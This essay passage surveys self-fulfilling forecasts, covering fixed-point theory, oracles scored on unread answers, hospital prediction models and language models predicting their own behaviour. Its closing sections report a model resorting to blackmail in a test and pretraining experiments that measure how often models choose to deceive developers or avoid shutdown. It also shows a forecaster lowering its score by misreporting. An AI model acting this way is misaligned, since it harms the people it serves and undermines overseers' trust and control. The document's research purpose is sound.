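Demski's example of a self-fulfilling belief is the railway platform in *Harry Potter*, which people can reach only if they believe they can pass through the wall. An agent that wants to catch the train should believe it can pass through. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident that it will, choosing an action also means choosing a fixed point.

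The agent may have trouble learning which fixed points exist. Suppose it is unsure how depositors respond to its forecasts for the bank, and it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. One is the true response. The other is that the probability of failure is always halfway between the forecast p and 95%, or (p + 0.95)/2. Averaging the two leaves 95% as the only fixed point. The agent publishes 95%, and the bank fails 95% of the time, as both hypotheses predict. The agent therefore gets no evidence against the false hypothesis and never discovers that a forecast of 5% would also have been calibrated.

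Repelling fixed points, which retraining moves away from, are even harder to reach. Demski imagines a news network, PNN, that forecasts bank runs. It forecasts as accurately as it can, and if several forecasts would come true, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. The number of runs is on average about 5% higher than PNN forecasts. A forecast of no runs would therefore come true, but reporters who start from any other forecast keep revising it upward. If they started at 20 runs a week and corrected the number weekly, they would forecast more than 40 after 15 weeks.

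PNN's executives ask the reporters to cut each honest forecast by 10%. Demski objects that the published numbers would then no longer be probabilities, and that viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

He presents this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof that good repelling points cannot be learned. The argument assumes that the agent publishes only forecasts it believes. An agency could find a repelling point by the halving method, but it would have to experiment on real banks and their depositors by publishing forecasts it expects to be false.

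### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to score forecasts only when they can't affect anything. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 for AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether anyone gets to read the answer. If not, the answer stays hidden until the event is settled, and the oracle then receives its score. It gets no score for answers that people read. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what happens when nobody reads the forecast, and it gains nothing by trying to steer events.

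The draw has to come after the oracle answers, or at least be hidden from it. Otherwise the oracle could answer carefully only when its answer would be scored.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for some purposes. An oracle scored on unread forecasts would predict 0.6 for the pupils at the school with a cutoff, which would get them help. A traffic forecast made this way is less helpful, because it may send every driver down a road that would have been clear if nobody had heard the forecast. The method also requires some forecasts to stay unread, so some pupils at risk will get no help.

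*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a weaker version for medicine. When doctors stop treatment because a model predicts death, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. The article proposes that later training give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would reduce the available data but limit how much a model learns from its own effects.

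A forecaster can also give a separate forecast for each action, such as a dropout risk of 0.6 without help and 0.3 with it. Both remain correct whatever the school decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* shows that the correct answer then doesn't depend on the forecast, but that ordinary proper scoring rules still don't ensure that the forecaster reports it.

The reason is that only one of the two forecasts gets tested. Suppose the school helps only if help would lower the risk by at least 40 points, and the true risk is 0.6 without help and 0.3 with it. If the forecaster reports these risks honestly, the school does nothing, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk without help is 0.75, the school helps, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected error falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

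### Evidence from hospitals

Some of the best evidence on these effects comes from medicine, because doctors act on forecasts and researchers can compare outcomes with and without them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves treatment for patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

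The harm can look like success. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and that with treatment 70% of patients with slow tumours survive and 50% of those with fast tumours do. Without treatment, survival in the fast group falls to 30%. Medical models are commonly measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When the hospital starts using the model and stops treating the fast group, the model's AUC rises from about 0.60 to 0.70.

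A calibration check would detect the change, because the model forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% of them now survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the forecasts become 30% for fast tumours and 70% for the rest, and both are correct. The new model is stable, and because the data include no treated patients with fast tumours, the hospital can't use them to find out what went wrong. The new model's average squared error is 0.21, lower than the original's 0.23 when everybody received treatment, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die.

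Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. In their setting, correct forecasts equal each group's survival rate at the time, so if the same forecasts are correct before and after deployment, survival has not changed in any group. A hospital should therefore expect its model's calibration to worsen for the patients the model helps.

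A randomized trial of electrocardiograms appears to have produced such a self-defeating forecast. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the trial included 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. For one group of patients, physicians received a report and a warning when an AI model predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of those patients died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The reduction was mainly among patients the model had classified as high-risk, whose hazard of death was 31% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). The control group serves the same purpose as Armstrong and O'Rorke's unread forecasts, since it shows what happens when physicians don't get the warning.

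Not every forecast changes the outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial of a model that checks electrocardiograms for signs that the heart is pumping weakly. Doctors ordered an echocardiogram, the usual follow-up test, for 17.1% of patients in the intervention group and 17.3% in the control group. Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups (4.3% and 4.5%). If the forecasts didn't lead doctors to order more tests, it isn't surprising that they had no detectable effect on deaths.

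*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a much larger effect but has a weaker design. Among 35,627 admissions, a model raised alerts for 2,906 patients. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, compared with 2.07% of the rest (about 15 arrests versus 31). The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but staff had decided whom to reassess. Patients who had an arrest before anyone could respond might also have counted among the rest. The alerts may well have helped, but this comparison can't show by how much.

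Human forecasts about coma patients raise the opposite concern. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that, after cardiac arrest, patients rarely died of brain injury unless doctors withdrew life support. Doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. Many patients with poor prognoses would probably have died or remained severely impaired anyway, so these deaths don't show that the forecasts were wrong. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that a forecast can prevent learning even when it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. Once doctors have stopped treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had continued.

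*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* gives some evidence that early pessimism can be wrong. In one study in the review, 14.5% of patients who began with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment. The delay lets doctors see more of what happens before their forecast can influence it.

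These cases also show why a developer has to choose the objective explicitly. Accuracy rises as the radiotherapy model's patients die and falls as the electrocardiogram model's patients survive. Perdomo notes that the loss doesn't have to measure accuracy. If y is 1 when a patient survives, a loss of −y favours predictors that bring about survival. But then the published forecasts may no longer match patients' actual chances of survival, so a hospital may prefer to forecast survival with and without treatment and choose the treatment separately.

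### Loans, elections and markets

There is less evidence outside medicine, and the Wisconsin study of dropout labels was inconclusive. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) points out that refusing a loan may itself push the applicant toward bankruptcy. It cites work showing that a model retrained on data its own predictions influenced can produce more false positives if people rely on it too heavily. It proposes detecting such influence by intervening on the predictions, because ordinary records do not separate the effect of a forecast from the reasons for making it.

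Election markets have the same problem. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that the price of a political bet can change how people act and so make the outcome more likely, and calls the market on Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race the clearest recent case. But donors, journalists and party officials were also reacting to polls, the debate and each other. The paper concedes that isolating the market's effect would take a natural experiment in which prices moved for unrelated reasons, or a statistical method not yet in the literature.

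### Language models as predictors of themselves

Direct measurements of how language models' forecasts change events are also scarce. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro about George Soros's theory that market prices influence the conditions they are supposed to reflect. The models then forecast anonymized data from the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. The effect on accuracy varied with the model and with how much past data it received. The forecasts could not affect events that were long over, so the experiment tests only whether models can reason about feedback.

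A language model's predictions about itself are different because the model also produces the behaviour it predicts. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, argues that language models are best understood as predictors that act by making their predictions come true. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads to doing it. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated."

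The essay's main example comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaved unethically in a test even after recognizing that the situation was artificial. The model was more likely to misbehave when it treated the test as a puzzle or a simulation than when it suspected a trap. According to the essay, the model continues the story in the way that seems most coherent. In one case, its reasoning included the statement that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario."

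This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model that had learned to guess what its testers wanted could behave in much the same way. The quotation is also a self-report, and Ackerman (2026) warns in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that models can draw convincing introspective statements from memorized text without self-knowledge. The essay acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model and suggests logical induction as a starting point.

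Suppose a model predicts that it will take some action with probability p, and then acts by sampling from that prediction. The response is then R(p) = p, so every value of p is a fixed point. Demski notes that when an agent's actions copy its probabilities in this way, every fixed point is neither attracting nor repelling. Accuracy therefore cannot determine how the model behaves. For example, a model that predicts it will deceive its user 45% of the time is as well calibrated as one that predicts 9%, provided each deceives at the rate it predicts.

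If so, something else must select the behaviour, and the training text is an obvious candidate. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. Two of the models also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

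| Training text | Scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, including on scenarios they did not cover, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not extend to other scenarios. Further training to make the models safe and helpful reduced the differences but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained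 on ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling alignment and misalignment, since what people write about AI influences how it behaves. The experiment is good evidence of that influence, at least in small models answering multiple-choice questions. But imitating the characters in the documents would produce the same results, so the experiment doesn't show that the models predict their own behaviour and then act to fulfil the prediction. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change what a model expects of itself without giving it new examples to imitate.

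On either explanation, developers have to choose which behaviour they want, because a model's accuracy about itself doesn't determine how it will behave. Tice and colleagues recommend adding examples of AI systems that behave well during pretraining. In their experiment, adding them only in the last 10% of base training achieved most of the benefit.
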